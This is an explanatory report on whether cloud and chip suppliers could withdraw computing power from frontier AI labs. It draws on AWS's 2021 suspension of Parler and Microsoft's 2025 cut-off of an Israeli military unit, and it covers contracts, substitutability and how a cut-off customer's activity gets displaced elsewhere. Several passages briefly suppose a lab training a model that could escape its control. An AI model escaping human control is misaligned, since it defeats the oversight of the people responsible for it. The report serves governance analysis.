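# Technology suppliers cutting off customers, and what it implies for withdrawing computing power from AI labs

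## Who supplies computing power to AI labs, and how can a supplier withdraw it?

AI models run on processing power, or compute, most of which comes from specialised chips in large data centres. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable models, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), they rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave.

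The managers of one of those cloud companies might conclude that a lab they serve is imposing serious risk on the public, perhaps by training a model that it may not be able to control or by selling one that helps people build weapons. They would then have to decide whether they should cut off the lab, and whether they could. Technology suppliers have cut off customers over harm before. Amazon suspended the social network Parler in 2021, and Microsoft disabled services to an Israeli military unit in 2025. How well those cases apply to AI labs depends on who supplies what to whom, and on where the lab and the chips end up afterwards.

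### From chip machines to the lab

The supply chain begins with chipmaking equipment. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography, which uses light of very short wavelength to print circuit patterns on silicon. The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines and sells them to chip manufacturers, above all TSMC in Taiwan. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates that TSMC fabricates about 90% of advanced chips.

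An AI chip also needs stacks of fast memory and a packaging step that joins the memory to the processor. In 2025, memory and packaging limited AI chip production more than the supply of processors did. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's supply of that memory and packaging, but only about 12% of the world's output of advanced processors.

Those four designers are Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. They decide what the chip does and pay a manufacturer to make it. Nvidia is the leading designer, and the trade credit insurer Atradius lists it with ASML and TSMC as the firms AI hardware particularly depends on. Nvidia and AMD sell chips to outside buyers. Google and Amazon design chips, called TPUs and Trainium respectively, mainly for their own data centres.

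A data centre supplies the chips with power, cooling and network connections. The biggest owners of data centres are the hyperscalers, a loose term for the largest cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. By Epoch AI's count, those three, Meta and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. SpaceX, which acquired Elon Musk's AI company xAI, also owns large data centres and rents out part of their capacity.

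Cloud companies then rent the machines to customers over the network. The cloud company often owns the data centre too, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that developers or outside investors part-own some facilities. It also notes that Microsoft gets some of the compute it rents to customers from smaller specialist clouds. A lab can therefore depend on a company with which it has no contract.

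Labs are at the end of the supply chain. OpenAI's main cloud suppliers have been Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic's are Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and since May 2026 it has also signed a series of deals with SpaceX, according to Forlini's (2026) report on the company's filing to go public, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Google DeepMind, Meta's AI division and the former xAI each belong to a company that owns an enormous stock of chips. The same management runs both the cloud company and the lab, so a cut-off would be an internal decision to stop. In late 2026, the possibility of an outside cloud company switching off a frontier lab therefore mostly concerns OpenAI and Anthropic.

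Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell compute to Anthropic, compete with it, own shares in it and buy its models. To reduce its dependence on them, Anthropic has begun a programme called Anthropic Direct. Partner companies find the land and power and run the data centres, and Anthropic leases the compute from them. This makes Anthropic somewhat less dependent on its competitors, but it still relies on other companies for its data centres.

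A lab depends on every company in this chain, so all of them are compute suppliers in a broad sense, but they could not all do the same thing to a lab. TSMC and ASML come closest to being chokepoints, stages with so few suppliers that a customer refused there has no adequate alternative. But neither can turn off chips already in use by stopping new supplies. TSMC fabricates processors roughly 16 weeks before the finished chips ship, so if it stopped starting new ones, deliveries would fall only after that delay. Because TSMC's customer is Nvidia or Google, the shortage would affect everyone who buys from them.

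A cloud company controls machines that are already running and knows which customer is using each one. For this reason, *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that cloud providers are a more precise instrument than controls on chip exports. But there is only one TSMC, while there are several cloud companies, so a lab cut off by one might move to another.

### What a lab loses

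Labs use compute mainly to train models and to run them. In training, the lab runs huge quantities of data through a model and adjusts its internal numbers until it performs well. Running a finished model, for example to answer a user's question, is called inference. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference and about half to research and development, which includes training runs and the many experiments that precede them. In 2024, the experiments took more compute than the final training runs.

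A lab that loses training capacity keeps its products and income, but its next model is delayed. Its users may notice nothing for months. If a lab loses inference capacity, its users immediately stop getting answers and it cannot bill for them. At OpenAI, this would affect around a billion users. The supplier would be harmed too, since the big clouds sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to their own business customers.

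Shutting out the users of an older model costs the lab money but does little directly about the danger from a model still in training. If a released model is already doing damage, cancelling next year's training run comes too late.

A supplier decides how much computing power a lab loses, but only partly controls whether the loss falls on research or on serving users. Anthropic has built software that assigns its work among several kinds of chip at several cloud providers, according to Forlini. If a lab with such a system lost machines that served its users, it could move the users onto machines it had meant for research. Replacing a lost training cluster with scattered inference capacity would be harder. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that training a large model has required chips in one place, whereas a lab can serve users from many smaller sites.

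### Five ways to withdraw

Compute withdrawal here means any decision by a supplier that reduces the compute available to a lab. The mildest form is refusing to sell new capacity while honouring existing contracts. The next mildest is non-renewal, where the supplier lets a contract run out. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute on long-term contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, so a supplier that relied on non-renewal might wait years, giving the lab time to find compute elsewhere.

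The remaining forms are cut-offs, in which the supplier stops some or all services to an existing customer. It can disable particular services and leave the rest running, as Microsoft did with the Israeli unit. It might, for example, close a lab's training cluster but leave its data storage and public product running. It can also suspend the customer, which stops access but allows it to be restored later, or terminate the contract.

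Heim and colleagues also list finer steps, such as stopping one computing job or reducing the resources a customer may use. They judged it highly feasible for a provider to shut a whole account, which providers already do routinely. In 2024, a provider could not single out one model unless it could look at the customer's code or data. A provider that wanted to stop only a specific dangerous model would probably have needed the lab's help.

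The order from mild to severe is only rough, because frontier labs grow so fast that getting no new capacity might well hurt a lab more than a week's suspension. OpenAI has disclosed that its computing fleet drew about 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, roughly tripling each year. A lab that planned to triple its compute again but could get no new capacity from any supplier would end the year with a third of the compute it had planned on.

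### What the contracts allow

Cloud customers agree to an acceptable use policy, the part of the contract that lists what they may not do with the service. The one from AWS (Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business) is short. It has six prohibitions:

- illegal or fraudulent activity
- violating the rights of others
- threatening or encouraging violence, terrorism or other serious harm
- child sexual exploitation
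- breaching the security of computers and networks
- spam

AWS may investigate a suspected violation and remove or disable the offending material. When deciding whether a violation has occurred, it may consider the customer's "ability and willingness to comply", including the customer's processes for finding prohibited content.

Nobody wrote this list with frontier AI in mind. The security clause could cover a lab whose model broke into other companies' computers, but nothing on the list covers training a model that might later escape the lab's control. Microsoft's policy comes a little closer by banning uses where "failure of the Online Service" could lead to death or serious injury. But that means a failure of Microsoft's own service, such as an outage that takes down a hospital system, and the danger from an AI model is more likely to arise while the service is working. Heim and colleagues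 suggest that providers add conditions on AI development to their terms, which would close the gap without waiting for a law.

A supplier may not need the acceptable use policy, however. The June 2026 version of AWS's standard Customer Agreement allows it to suspend any or all services "immediately upon notice" if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk to AWS or any third party, or could expose either to liability. Because "any third party" is broad, a lawyer could argue that a dangerous model poses such a risk. AWS may also terminate the agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice, whereas it promises at least 12 months' notice before retiring an important feature that a customer uses.

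The reason for termination affects what data the customer can retrieve. If AWS terminates without cause, on 30 days' notice, it keeps the customer's data for another 30 days and lets the customer retrieve it if its bills are paid. AWS makes no such promise when it terminates for cause, so a lab that kept no copy elsewhere could lose its model weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model. Microsoft's standard terms are more restrained. Microsoft commits to suspending service only as far as reasonably necessary, and to giving reasonable notice unless it believes it must act immediately.

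Ordinary customers accept these terms by clicking a button, but large labs negotiate their own. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes several of Anthropic's agreements, based on its public filing. Those with Microsoft, Google and Amazon commit Anthropic to minimum spending into the 2030s whether or not it uses the capacity, and Anthropic can leave only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to correct the breach. Anthropic and SpaceX can each cancel on 90 days' written notice once initial periods end in January and March 2027. So at least one supplier of a frontier lab will soon be able to end its contract without proving that the lab did anything wrong.

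### What a precedent could show

A supplier's right to withdraw compute has little effect if the lab can replace it by the next day. Substitutability is how quickly, cheaply and fully a customer can replace what a supplier stops providing. A bakery whose flour mill stops delivering can buy from another mill the next day, at a slightly higher price, and make nearly the same bread. But if the firm that built its one custom oven refuses to repair it, the bakery may be shut for months. Compute is between these two cases. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier labs, so other capacity exists, but much of it is already in use.

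Displacement is the movement of a lab's work to another supplier, or of the withdrawn compute to another lab. If a cloud company cuts off a lab, the lab may carry on with a different provider. The first company, left with idle chips in a market that Anthropic's filing calls "intensely competitive", may rent them to a rival lab doing the same kind of work.

Calling an earlier cut-off a precedent can mislead unless it is clear what the case is a precedent for. It might show that suppliers may lawfully act, in which case the evidence is the contract and any court ruling on it. It might show that suppliers are willing to act, but that depends on how much they gave up. Dropping a small customer reveals little about how a company would treat one that has promised it tens of billions of dollars. Or it might show that acting reduces harm, in which case the evidence is what the customer did in the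 following weeks and who took its business. A supplier can act lawfully and immediately but still change nothing if a competitor has the customer running again by the end of the month.

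## What happened when Amazon suspended Parler?

Parler, a social network launched in 2018 as a lightly moderated alternative to Twitter, became popular with supporters of Donald Trump. It had a rule against inciting violence, but relied on volunteer "jurors" to flag offending posts and vote on whether to remove them. By January 2021 the company claimed 15 million accounts, and about 2.3 million people used the site each day. AWS had hosted the site since June 2018, and Parler had no other host.

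### From the warnings to the shutdown

Around the time of the November 2020 presidential election, AWS began to receive reports of violent posts on Parler. AWS later told the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington that it had repeatedly raised these posts with Parler and received no timely or adequate response, according to the court's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021). The posts included explicit calls to harm politicians, business leaders, schoolteachers and Black Lives Matter activists, as O'Brien (2021) reported in *Amazon doesn't have to restore Parler web service, judge says*. But Parler's *Complaint* (2021), from a later lawsuit, alleged that AWS had never expressed a major concern in two years, and had called Parler's handling of problem posts "okay" two days before announcing the suspension.

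On 6 January 2021, Trump's supporters stormed the US Capitol to try to overturn the election result. Some had used Parler and other services to plan the attack. Twitter and Facebook banned Trump on 8 January, and people speculated that he would move to Parler. Parler reported that installations of its app rose 355%. Its moderators fell behind, and the company later acknowledged a backlog of 26,000 posts that potentially encouraged violence.

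Google removed Parler from its app store on 8 January. Apple gave the company 24 hours to produce a plan for better moderation and removed the app on 9 January. Neither removal affected people who had already installed the app. Also on 9 January, AWS emailed Parler to say that it would suspend all services at 11:59 p.m. Pacific time on Sunday 10 January. AWS said that Parler had no effective process for complying with its terms and posed "a very real risk to public safety". It suspended the services that Sunday night, and the whole site went offline.

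### Why the judge refused to restore service

Parler sued on the morning of 11 January, asking the federal court in Seattle to make AWS host it again. It made three claims:

- Antitrust: AWS had conspired with Twitter to get rid of a competitor, in violation of the Sherman Act, the main US law against agreements that restrain trade.
- Breach of contract: AWS had not given Parler 30 days to put right any breach.
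- Tortious interference: AWS had deliberately damaged Parler's business relationships, for an improper purpose or by improper means.

On 21 January, Judge Barbara Rothstein denied Parler's request for a preliminary injunction, an order that lasts until the court has decided the case. To get one, a claimant normally has to show that it will probably win, that it will probably suffer harm that money cannot repair, that the balance of hardship favours it, and that the order would serve the public interest.

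Parler had almost no evidence for its antitrust claim. An AWS executive swore that, as far as they knew, the company had never discussed Parler with Twitter, and Parler produced no evidence that it had. Parler argued that AWS's stated reasons must be a pretext, because AWS had taken no action against Twitter, whose users posted similar content. But AWS did not host Twitter's main feed. It had signed a contract to do so in December 2020 but had not yet started.

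Parler's contract claim depended on two neighbouring clauses. Parler relied on the first, which allowed either side to terminate for a material breach that the other had failed to fix within 30 days of being told about it. The second allowed AWS to terminate "immediately upon notice" whenever it had the right to suspend, which it had whenever the customer was in breach. AWS therefore did not have to give a customer in breach 30 days to fix the problem.

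AWS insisted that it had only suspended Parler, not terminated its contract. Rothstein found that the distinction made no difference to the claim at that stage, because Parler's breach, which it did not deny, would have justified either step. The interference claim also failed, because a company that exercises its contractual rights in good faith is not interfering improperly.

Parler also said that it faced "extinction". Rothstein made no finding on that, but noted Parler's admission that damages could compensate for much of its harm. She accepted that Parler might lose more money than AWS, but weighed this against AWS's interest in preventing its services from being used to promote violence. She also rejected any suggestion that the public interest favoured making AWS host the posts.

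These conclusions were Rothstein's forecast of who would win, made ten days into the case, before either side had obtained the other's internal documents. She said she was not dismissing Parler's claims. She did not decide whether AWS's stated reason was its real one, or whether AWS enforced its policy evenly.

The ruling is a limited precedent for AI labs. Parler conceded the breach, and a lab accused of dangerous training would almost certainly contest it. Amazon's acceptable use policy was also broader then, covering harmful activities and "otherwise objectionable" content. Rothstein's point about damages applies more readily to labs. If money can make up for much of a customer's loss, a court may leave the customer offline and settle the compensation later. That helps a supplier that wants to act quickly, although it could eventually owe enormous damages for wrongly cutting off a frontier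 lab.

### How the lawsuit ended

Parler withdrew the federal case on 2 March 2021, keeping the right to sue again, and filed a new one in state court the same day, Law Street Media reported. It now sought money for breach of contract, unfair trade practices and defamation, according to MyNorthwest, and it no longer asked for hosting. Amazon moved the new case to federal court a day later. On 17 September, Rothstein sent it back to state court, The Chronicle reported. No later judgment is known, so the courts appear never to have finally decided whether AWS broke the contract.

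It is also unclear how much the suspension cost Parler. In its second lawsuit, the company said it had been worth a billion dollars just before the suspension. Its board dismissed John Matze, the chief executive, on 29 January 2021, less than three weeks after the site went down, and he sued over the stake he lost. At the trial in 2026, a valuation expert testified that Parler had little value when Matze left and that insiders' estimates in the hundreds of millions were "speculation", according to Law360's *Parler Wasn't Worth Much When CEO Was Fired, Jury Told*. The jury awarded Matze nearly $11.1 million. The verdict doesn't show whether the billion-dollar figure was inflated or the shutdown had destroyed most of that value.

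### Five weeks to find a new host

On 9 January, Matze told users that Parler might be unavailable for up to a week while it rebuilt. It was down for 35 days, and getting back into the app stores took much longer:

- 10 January 2021: Parler moved the registration of its web address to Epik, a company known for serving far-right sites. This kept the address alive but did not provide anywhere to run the network. (Epik itself used AWS for many of its own servers, so Amazon was still serving Parler indirectly.)
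- By 18 January: Parler had approached six potential hosts. All of them refused, put off by what had happened with AWS, as the company said in a court filing that Rosenblatt (2021) described in *Parler loses early legal battle to get its Trump-friendly social network back*.
- 17 January: a single page with a message from Matze appeared at the old address. DDoS-Guard, a Russian-owned company, protected it from attacks. Nobody could post.
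- 15 February: existing users could log in again. The new host was SkySilk, a small cloud company in Los Angeles. Posts from before the shutdown were gone.
- 17 May: Apple let a modified app back into its store, after refusing one in February.
- 2 September 2022: Google followed.

Matze said Parler was hard to restore because it had depended heavily on Amazon's engineering and because Amazon's decision had scared off vendors, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Dead end for Parler*. Better engineering might have shortened the move, but Parler would still have needed a company willing to host it.

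Parler came back much smaller. The analytics firm Sensor Tower counted 517,000 downloads of the app in December 2020 and 11,000 in June 2021. By January 2022, the site had between 700,000 and a million active users. Amazon's suspension was not the only cause of the decline. Downloads had already dropped sharply in December from their peak after the election, and iPhone owners could not install the app for most of the following spring.

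In 2022 Parler's owners set up a new parent company and bought a cloud provider, hoping to sell hosting to other businesses at risk of losing theirs. The media company Starboard bought the parent in April 2023 and took the social network offline the same day (Morris, 2023, *New owners plan to temporarily shut down the Parler social media network*). Another group bought Parler that December and planned to relaunch it without Amazon, according to Fortune (2023).

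The new owners have since bought network equipment in 25 locations from a bankrupt company for $7.5 million, the trade publication Data Center Dynamics reported. Ryan Rhodes, the chief executive, said of other apps that "AWS can take them down, they can't take us down". He claimed 16 million users in October 2024, though Data Center Dynamics considered the site's real size unclear. A supplier that cuts off a customer can lose its leverage over that customer, which has a strong reason never to depend on it again.

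### Where the users went

Even a temporary shutdown might have done some good if Parler's users had spent less time on fringe social media while it lasted. Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media*, using data from the Nielsen Company, which pays people to let it track their devices. They looked at visits to Parler and ten other fringe platforms, including Gab, Rumble and Telegram, by 76,677 desktop users and 36,028 mobile users in the United States from August 2020 to June 2021.

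Total use of these platforms was higher during the shutdown than before it. That alone doesn't mean that the suspension backfired, since the attack on the Capitol could have drawn in people who had never used Parler. So the researchers compared 344 people who had spent more than three minutes on Parler in December 2020 with 652 similar people who had used the other fringe platforms but had spent less than three minutes on Parler. They then used a method called difference-in-differences, which takes the change in one group's behaviour and subtracts the change in the other's. The model was:

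Y_it = γP_t + λT_i + δP_tT_i + ε_it

Here Y_it records whether person i visited the platforms on day t. P_t is 1 during the shutdown and 0 before it, and T_i is 1 for Parler users and 0 for the comparison group. The change common to both groups is γ, the standing difference between them is λ, and ε_it is whatever the model leaves unexplained. The researchers wanted δ, the extra change among Parler users. They estimated it separately for each set of platforms:

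| Change in the chance of a visit on a given day | Desktop | Mobile |
|---|---|---|
| Parler | −7.4 percentage points | −17.6 percentage points |
| Other fringe platforms | +10.9 percentage points | +15.9 percentage points |
| All fringe platforms, including Parler | no significant change | no significant change |

The first two rows do not add up to the third because someone who visited both Parler and Gab on the same day counts in each. With 95% confidence, the increase on other platforms was between about 6 and 16 points on desktop and between 10 and 22 on mobile. So users left Parler, but most of the activity seems to have moved to other platforms. This displacement happened even though Parler itself could not find a host.

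The estimate assumes that both groups would have changed in the same way without the suspension. They had moved in parallel through December, which makes the assumption credible, but January 2021 was a very unusual month. A bigger limitation is that the study measured only visits, so it could not show whether people read or wrote as many calls for violence on Gab as they had on Parler. Amazon had said it wanted to stop violent plans to disrupt the presidential transition, and Parler was offline on inauguration day. Scattering its users across ten platforms for those few weeks might have made planning harder even if they spent just as much time online, but nobody has shown that it did.

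Removing individuals seems to work better than removing a whole site. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) found that influencers received less attention across the internet after they were banned. A possible reason for the difference is that an influencer on a large platform reaches many people who would not go looking for him, whereas Parler's users had already sought out a fringe site.

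The suspension may have had more effect on Parler's conduct. When Parler returned, it said it would use software and people to monitor violent content, and would put a filter over posts attacking people for their race, sex or religion. *Impact of Stricter Content Moderation on Parler's Users' Discourse* (2023) compared posts before and after the rules changed. Toxic language fell on every measure used, and users shared fewer conspiracy and pseudoscience articles but linked to questionable sources more often. Part of the improvement could be because some of the angriest users had left for Gab or Telegram.

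Apple probably deserves some of the credit for the new rules. In February it refused to readmit Parler to its app store because it could still easily find Nazi symbols and slurs on the site. It relented only when Parler offered an iPhone version that blocked posts Parler had identified as hateful. Apple had more leverage than Amazon because Parler could replace its host but had no other app store through which to reach iPhone owners. Even so, Apple got those posts blocked only in the iPhone app, and they stayed available on the web.

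### A last resort, or private power over speech?

Amazon called the suspension a "last resort". It said that it had warned Parler for weeks, that the violent posts had kept coming, and that people had just died in an attack that some of Parler's users had encouraged. The law professor Eric Goldman defended the decision in *Court Rejects Parler's Demand That Amazon Host Its Services*, on his blog. He argued that Amazon knew users might be conspiring to commit federal crimes, and that the law shielding online companies from liability for their users' posts does not protect them from federal prosecution. He also thought Parler had brought the shutdown on itself by relying on one supplier for an essential service.

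The objection to the suspension is that a handful of companies own the infrastructure that most online speech depends on, and can remove a speaker without a hearing. This objection does not depend on the First Amendment, which binds only the government and which Parler did not invoke. AWS did not, and perhaps could not, remove only the violent posts. It took down everything that millions of people had written on Parler, though most of them had broken no rule. Ben Wizner, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, said at the time that he was concerned about neutrality when an infrastructure provider such as AWS refused service.

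Parler also questioned Amazon's consistency, pointing out that "Hang Mike Pence" had been a top trend on Twitter on 8 January, with over 14,000 tweets. Activists and technology workers were publicly pressing Amazon, Apple and Google to drop Parler. Goldman's co-author Venkat Balasubramani agreed that Parler had a weak case, but he found the outcome on the 30-day clause unfair, doubted that AWS treated all its customers alike, and thought current events and public relations had prompted the decision.

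Both sides can be right. A backlog of 26,000 posts is hard to dismiss as a pretext, and AWS might well have kept sending warnings if nobody had stormed the Capitol. The speech objection is weaker against withdrawing the compute an AI lab uses for training, because that takes no existing service away from anyone. It applies more clearly to shutting down a public model that people use to write and find information. The worry about a supplier judging its own case, under pressure from whoever is loudest at the time, applies to both.

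### Several suppliers within days

Amazon's suspension would have done much less damage on its own. Parler might have moved to another large cloud within a week, as Matze first expected. But in the same few days it also lost both major app stores and several of the smaller services a website needs. Twilio stopped sending the codes that users needed to log in securely. Okta withdrew the software that controlled access to some of Parler's internal tools, and ScyllaDB ended its database contract. Matze said the company's lawyers left too. DigitalOcean, one of the smaller clouds that could have hosted Parler, indicated that it would not.

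There is no evidence that these companies planned this together. Doing so could have raised antitrust problems. They were reacting to the same riot and public pressure, and to each other. Once AWS had publicly called Parler a danger, any company that took it on would have had to defend that choice. The refusals therefore came close together, much as they have for other extremist sites after mass shootings.

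Cutting off a customer works only while every adequate supplier refuses to serve it. Parler came back online once one company, SkySilk, agreed to host it. SkySilk said that it did not condone hate but rejected the role of "judge, jury, and executioner". By then the inauguration had passed and Parler had promised stricter moderation, so hosting it was less risky than it would have been in January.

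## What happened when Microsoft cut off an Israeli military unit?

Unit 8200 is the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, roughly equivalent to the US National Security Agency. It kept recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some of the services the unit used, but the unit had reportedly already moved the recordings elsewhere. Amazon had taken all of Parler offline in one night, whereas Microsoft kept supplying Israel's Ministry of Defence with its other services.

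### A review that missed the recordings

During the war in Gaza that followed Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, journalists and employees repeatedly asked what Microsoft was doing for the Israeli military. The Associated Press found several Azure subscriptions tied to Unit 8200 in internal Microsoft data, according to Manila Bulletin's *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025). Microsoft reviewed the matter internally and hired an outside firm to help.

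Microsoft (2025) reported in May that it had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents, and had found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or its AI to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's Ministry of Defense had broken Microsoft's terms of service. It added that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own machines, or what the ministry did in other companies' clouds.

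The recordings were on Microsoft's own servers, so neither blind spot explains the failure. The Institute for Human Rights and Business later gave a simpler explanation in *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*. It thought the review had cleared Microsoft partly because the best-informed people had told the reviewers less than others had.

### What the journalists found

On 6 August 2025, The Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published a joint investigation. They had spoken to 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and The Guardian had obtained internal Microsoft documents.

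According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021. Sariel won his support for a customised, separate area within Azure, and Microsoft engineers then built it with the unit. The unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of suspects. With Azure, it began storing the calls of millions of people, and its unofficial goal was "a million calls an hour".

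By July 2025 the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. The journalists could not tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Later reports, including Calcalist's *Microsoft cuts off Israel's Unit 8200 from cloud services after surveillance revelations*, put the unit's intercepted calls at around 8,000 terabytes.

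Three intelligence sources told the journalists the unit had used the recordings to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources also insisted the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. Microsoft denied that its leaders had known about the surveillance. It said Nadella had attended only ten minutes of the 2021 meeting and that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity. The army said Microsoft had never worked with it on storing or processing data. This is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft reported seven weeks later.

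Pressure on Microsoft had been building before the article. In May, an engineer interrupted Nadella's speech at the company's annual conference. In July, 60 investors, whose shares were worth only $80 million, asked Microsoft to re-examine how it monitored customers who misuse AI.

The earlier protests had led to a review but not to a cut-off. The August article seems to have made the difference because it was specific. When Microsoft opened a second review on 15 August, it said the article had raised "additional and precise allegations". A claim that one unit keeps phone recordings in one Dutch data centre is much easier to check than a general complaint that Azure supports a war, because the company can look up who is storing how much there.

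The location also created a legal problem, because data held in the Netherlands and Ireland comes under the European Union's privacy law. IHRB reported that this exposure alarmed Microsoft. Staff also kept up the pressure, and protesters occupied the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, during the second review. It is impossible to say how much principle, embarrassment and the risk of a fine each contributed to the eventual decision.

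### Checking a customer without opening its files

Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to run the second review, with technical help from a consultancy. The reviewers could not look at the ministry's data, because Microsoft promises customers that it will not open their content in this kind of investigation. They studied Microsoft's business records instead, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages.

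On 25 September, Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the reviewers had found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's report. The evidence included information on the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Smith thanked The Guardian and said that some of its sources had information Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments.

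A cloud company's records can show how much a customer stores, in which country, and which AI services it pays for, but not whether the files are phone calls or whose calls they are. People inside the unit had told the journalists what the files were and whose calls they contained. Without Microsoft's records, though, the journalists could not be sure how much of the data was the unit's.

Microsoft also put some of the burden of proof on the customer. According to its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, released in June 2026, Microsoft gave the ministry's representatives a chance to show that they had used the disabled services in line with its terms. This approach lets a supplier act on strong but incomplete evidence without breaking its promise of privacy. A cloud company that suspected an AI lab would probably have incomplete evidence too, since it could see the size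 of a computing job more easily than its purpose.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Microsoft chose and paid the law firm, Covington, and published only a summary of its findings. Smith also announced the cut-off before Covington had finished, though Microsoft says the factual findings did not change afterwards.

### What Microsoft switched off and what it kept running

Smith said that Microsoft had "ceased and disabled a set of services to a unit within" the ministry. He did not name the unit, but The Guardian identified it as Unit 8200. Fabian reports in *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data* that Microsoft had told Israeli officials the week before.

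Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including particular cloud storage and AI services. An Azure subscription is a kind of account that groups services and their bills, so Microsoft can disable one while others keep running. Microsoft has not published a list of the disabled subscriptions, and outsiders can't tell what share of the unit's computing they covered.

Microsoft continued to supply the ministry with:

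- software and professional services
- other Azure cloud services
- other Azure AI services, including language translation
- help in defending Israel's computer networks against attack, which it provides to the government more widely

Dozens of Israeli army units had bought cloud services from Microsoft, and the company announced action against one.

Disabling a few services does less collateral damage than suspending the customer entirely. Amazon had removed every post on Parler to stop the violent ones. Microsoft could stop hosting an archive of phone calls without weakening a country's defences against hackers. A supplier may find a limited step easier to justify and therefore take it sooner. Microsoft had built a separate area for the unit, which probably made it easier to find what to turn off.

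But the method fails if the customer moves the harmful activity to services that are still running. The military kept its other subscriptions, and Microsoft could not see what was in those either. Similarly, if a supplier closed one of an AI lab's computing clusters and left the others running, the lab might move the dangerous training run to one of those.

Microsoft also gave up little money. In 2023 it had expected the partnership with Unit 8200 to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. Even $900 million over that period would be $180 million a year, less than 0.1% of the $281.7 billion in revenue that Microsoft reported for its 2025 financial year. The decision had political downsides, because Microsoft was acting against the military of a close US ally in wartime, but it gave up far less money than it would by dropping a frontier lab.

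### Where the data went

Microsoft announced the cut-off fifty days after the article. The Guardian reported in September that the unit had moved its recordings out of the Netherlands in that time, apparently within days of the article. Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* gave the amount as up to 8,000 terabytes. The reported destination was AWS, according to JNS's *Microsoft cuts off Israeli military unit over mass surveillance allegations*.

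In December 2025, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and the campaign group Ekō filed a complaint with Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which regulates Microsoft in the EU. The complaint included screenshots from whistleblowers inside Microsoft. According to The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland* (2025), the council alleged that a bulk transfer to Israel began on 7 August, one day after the article, and that Microsoft made it possible by raising the ministry's storage quotas, which limit how much data a customer can move in or out at one time. The council also alleged that Microsoft opened its review on 15 August, only after this help was complete.

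If 8,000 terabytes did leave in those eight days, the unit was moving about 1,000 terabytes a day, so the quotas could well have mattered. Microsoft replied that customers own their data and that the customer had chosen to transfer it, as AFP's *Microsoft faces complaint in EU over Israeli surveillance data* (2025) reported. It also denied that the transfer had impeded its investigation. The ministry could have chosen to move the data and still needed Microsoft's help to do it. No regulator has published a finding on whether Microsoft gave that help knowingly.

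Microsoft has confirmed that the customer moved data in August, before the cut-off. It also told The Irish Times that the customer ended up storing the data with another provider, which it did not name. But in June 2026 Microsoft wrote only that, according to public reporting, the ministry "apparently planned" to move the data to a competing cloud.

The reports about Israel and Amazon don't necessarily conflict. The unit might have copied the recordings to military servers first, or to a data centre that another cloud company runs in Israel. The army already used AWS for some of its data, as +972 Magazine had reported. But neither Amazon nor the Israeli military has confirmed where the recordings went, and no published document proves that Amazon has them.

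How much the unit lost is less clear. Military officials told Israeli reporters that the unit had expected the cut-off and backed everything up, and that the army's operations had not suffered, but they had an obvious reason to say so. Copying audio files is also easier than moving the system for searching and analysing the calls, which the unit had spent years building with Microsoft's engineers. Nobody has shown whether the unit got that system working elsewhere, or how quickly.

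A criminal case in the United States suggests that the backup was incomplete. Prosecutors accuse Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, a man from Gaza, of taking part in the attack of 7 October 2023. Their evidence includes six recordings of phone calls from that day. The Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, had collected 50 recordings and given those six to the FBI. According to The Yeshiva World's *Evidence at Risk* (October 2026), a Shin Bet representative later told the FBI that Israeli authorities have been unable to open the originals since September 2025 because Microsoft blocked the cloud services that held them.

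Al-Muhtadi has asked the court to stop authentication of the recordings. No ruling is known, and the FBI still has its copies. The Shin Bet's statement also doesn't mean that anyone deleted the originals. Perhaps the unit copied its main archive but missed some files, or the Shin Bet kept them separately. Either way, the officials' claim that no information was lost now looks doubtful.

The delay shows a difficulty for suppliers. By announcing a review before restricting anything, Microsoft gave the unit almost six weeks to prepare. Freezing the account on 6 August would have kept the recordings in place, but Microsoft would have had to lock an army out of its own files in wartime on the basis of a newspaper article. It could perhaps have left the quotas unchanged while it investigated, which would have slowed the transfer without cutting off anyone's access.

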